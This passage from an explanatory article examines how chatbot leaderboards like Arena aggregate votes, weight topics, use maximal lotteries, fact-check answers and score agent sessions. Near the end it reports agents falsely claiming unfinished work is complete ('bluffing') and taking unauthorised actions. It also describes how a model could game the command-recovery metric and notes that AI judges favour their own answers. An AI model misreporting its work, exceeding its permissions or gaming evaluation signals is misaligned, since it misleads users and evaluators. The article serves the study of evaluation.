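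That success is encouraging for any site that relies on volunteers. But the Xbox survey asked people which party they supported and how they had voted in 2008, both excellent predictors of their vote in 2012. Nobody has found an equally good predictor of which chatbot a person will prefer. Pollsters can also check a poll against the official election result, but no such result exists for a chatbot ranking.

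### Scoring the voters

Statisticians can estimate each judge's reliability from the votes alone, without knowing which votes are correct. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene did this for doctors who had assessed the same patients. Their method starts with the majority's view of each patient, measures how often each doctor disagrees with it, gives the more reliable doctors more weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

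This makes sense for patients because each has one true condition, but a chatbot prompt often has no single best answer. Suppose 80% of voters like short answers and choose the concise model A over model B 80% of the time. The other 20% like detail and choose B 80% of the time. A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, which corresponds to a lead of 131 points.

Liu and colleagues' am-ELO would give the second group, who like detailed answers, a negative reliability, so their votes for B would count as evidence that A is better. If the majority's reliability is set at 1, A's estimated win rate rises to 80% and its lead to 241 points.

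Zhao and colleagues, who studied random voting, suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of models with other people's, since careful people may disagree about single answers but agree more about which models are good. This would help with chance disagreements, but not with voters whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's. Repeating comparisons and including absurd answers would be a safer way to measure reliability, because neither requires a voter to agree with the majority.

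### A different ranking for each use

If people want different things, a site can publish several rankings. Arena already divides its results by subject, and its *Product Changelog* (2026) records seven new web development categories in May. Separate rankings help readers whose needs match a category, and they avoid the decision a single ranking requires about how much each group should count.

Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets readers set the weights themselves. A company that makes tutoring software, for example, could remove programming questions and count school subjects more heavily, then read sample questions to check whether a category fits. Suppose model X wins 60% of battles about maths and 45% about writing, while Y wins 50% and 54%. With equal weights, X leads by 52.5% to 52%, but if writing counts for 80%, Y leads by 53.2% to 48%.

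The tool corrects for an unsuitable mix of questions, but it still relies on Arena's voters to judge the answers. It also bases each result on fewer votes. When the data is divided into 53 topics, each model has an average of roughly 97 battles per topic. That gives a margin of about ±69 points, so the ranking for one narrow topic may mostly reflect chance. Readers could also adjust the weights until their favourite model comes first.

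Jung and colleagues tried the tool with ten people who had experience developing or evaluating AI models. The participants explored how different priorities changed the ranking, which suggests that the tool is usable. A study of that size can't show whether the tool leads people to choose better models.

### Choosing by lottery

Voters as a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking can represent such a cycle, because whichever model comes first loses to another. A maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s, gives each model a probability instead of a rank. It chooses the probabilities so that a model drawn at random from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against every rival:

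*p*₁ × P(1 beats *j*) + *p*₂ × P(2 beats *j*) + … ≥ ½, for every rival *j*

A model drawn against itself counts as half a win. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the probability in the lottery. If three models beat one another in a circle by equal margins, each gets one third.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the method with two language groups. The table gives each group's win rates and the combined rates for two slightly different mixes of voters.

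| Contest | English speakers | Spanish speakers | 49% English | 51% English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| B against C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A against C | 80% | 20% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

When 51% of voters speak English, A beats both rivals and the lottery always picks A. When 49% do, A narrowly loses to C, and C's chance of being picked rises from zero to 49.5%, the same as A's, while B's is 1%. Bradley–Terry scores barely change between the two mixes and rank A first and C last in both.

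Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which protects the group that would do worst. In this example, the fully robust version gives A two thirds of the probability and B one third. A model drawn from this lottery wins at least 40% of the time against any rival in every language group, whereas A alone would win only 20% of the time against C among Spanish speakers.

On Arena's data, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one split the probability among Gemini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. When Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on votes they had set aside, the worst-served language groups did better and the best-served did slightly worse. The evidence for small groups is thin, though, because a fifth of the Chinese votes is about 500, or two for each pair of models.

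Maximal lotteries also limit the benefit of entering copies of a model, since exact copies only split the original's probability. The lotteries don't remove the luck that makes one copy appear better than another. They also don't correct for careless votes or a preference for long answers, because they start from the same win rates. They work better for a service that can send different users to different models than for a buyer who has to choose one.

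### Checking facts as well as votes

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact checks and gives factual accuracy a default weight of 25%. Arena labelled more than 2 million factual claims in about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. The fact checks address errors that voters miss, such as false statements made in a confident tone.

The 25% weight reflects a judgment about what users should value. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* points out that a model can avoid all false claims by making none, so a weight of 100% would reward useless answers. Readers can't yet choose another weight on the ranking page, although Arena says its method would allow this.

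Another change that month does less to correct voters' biases. AutoEval scores new models with reward models trained on millions of Arena votes, so developers don't have to wait for people to vote. A reward model that has learned to favor long or flattering answers will give higher scores to models that write them. AI judges may also add biases of their own, since Arena (2026) found that language models chose their own answers 70% more often than humans did.

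### Results from agent sessions

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands, searching the web and writing files. Arena assigns a model at random to each session and measures what happens, rather than asking people to compare two answers. The ranking originally averaged five signals, which Arena revised in November.

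| Signal | What counts as good | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task is "approve" | User |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's response to a correction | User |
| Command recovery | The agent needs few attempts to recover from a failed command | Log |
| Tool errors | The agent doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist | Log |

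For each signal, a model's score is the average result in its own sessions minus the average across all models, with each model counted equally. If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and the average is 62%, its score is 8 percentage points.

Random assignment should spread harsh users, bored users and programmers evenly among the models. In Krosnick's terms, people also have stronger motivation, because they are judging work they asked for, often after trying to use it, and so have more reason to notice whether it succeeds. Their task is easier too, because they don't have to read a second answer that they may not need.

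But assigning models at random doesn't ensure that the same kinds of users respond. Suppose two models each succeed in 600 of 1,000 tasks. With the first, 20% of users click a button whether or not they are satisfied, so it gets 120 approvals and 80 disapprovals, or 60% approval. With the second, satisfied users click at the same rate, but the model is so friendly that only 10% of dissatisfied users click "disapprove". It gets 120 approvals and 40 disapprovals, or 75% approval. Its approval rate is 15 points higher even though it completed no more tasks, and Arena mentions no correction for this in its account of the method.

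Users can also approve work that they wrongly believe is finished, much as they can vote for a chatbot's confident mistake. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". In October, Arena added a separate Alignment Index, which compares 27 models over 90,000 sessions and counts false claims of completion along with unauthorised actions.

Log signals don't depend on anyone's taste or attention, but they cover only part of what users want. An agent can recover from every failed command and still build the wrong website. The recovery count stops at the next command that works, even a trivial one, so a model trained on this signal might learn to run easy commands after each failure.

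The mix of tasks still depends on who visits. In one week, writing and debugging code made up about 26% of 160,480 agent tasks, while research and planning made up about 11% each. Arena can reweight these categories for a company with different needs, but reweighting can't account for kinds of work that visitors never bring to the site.
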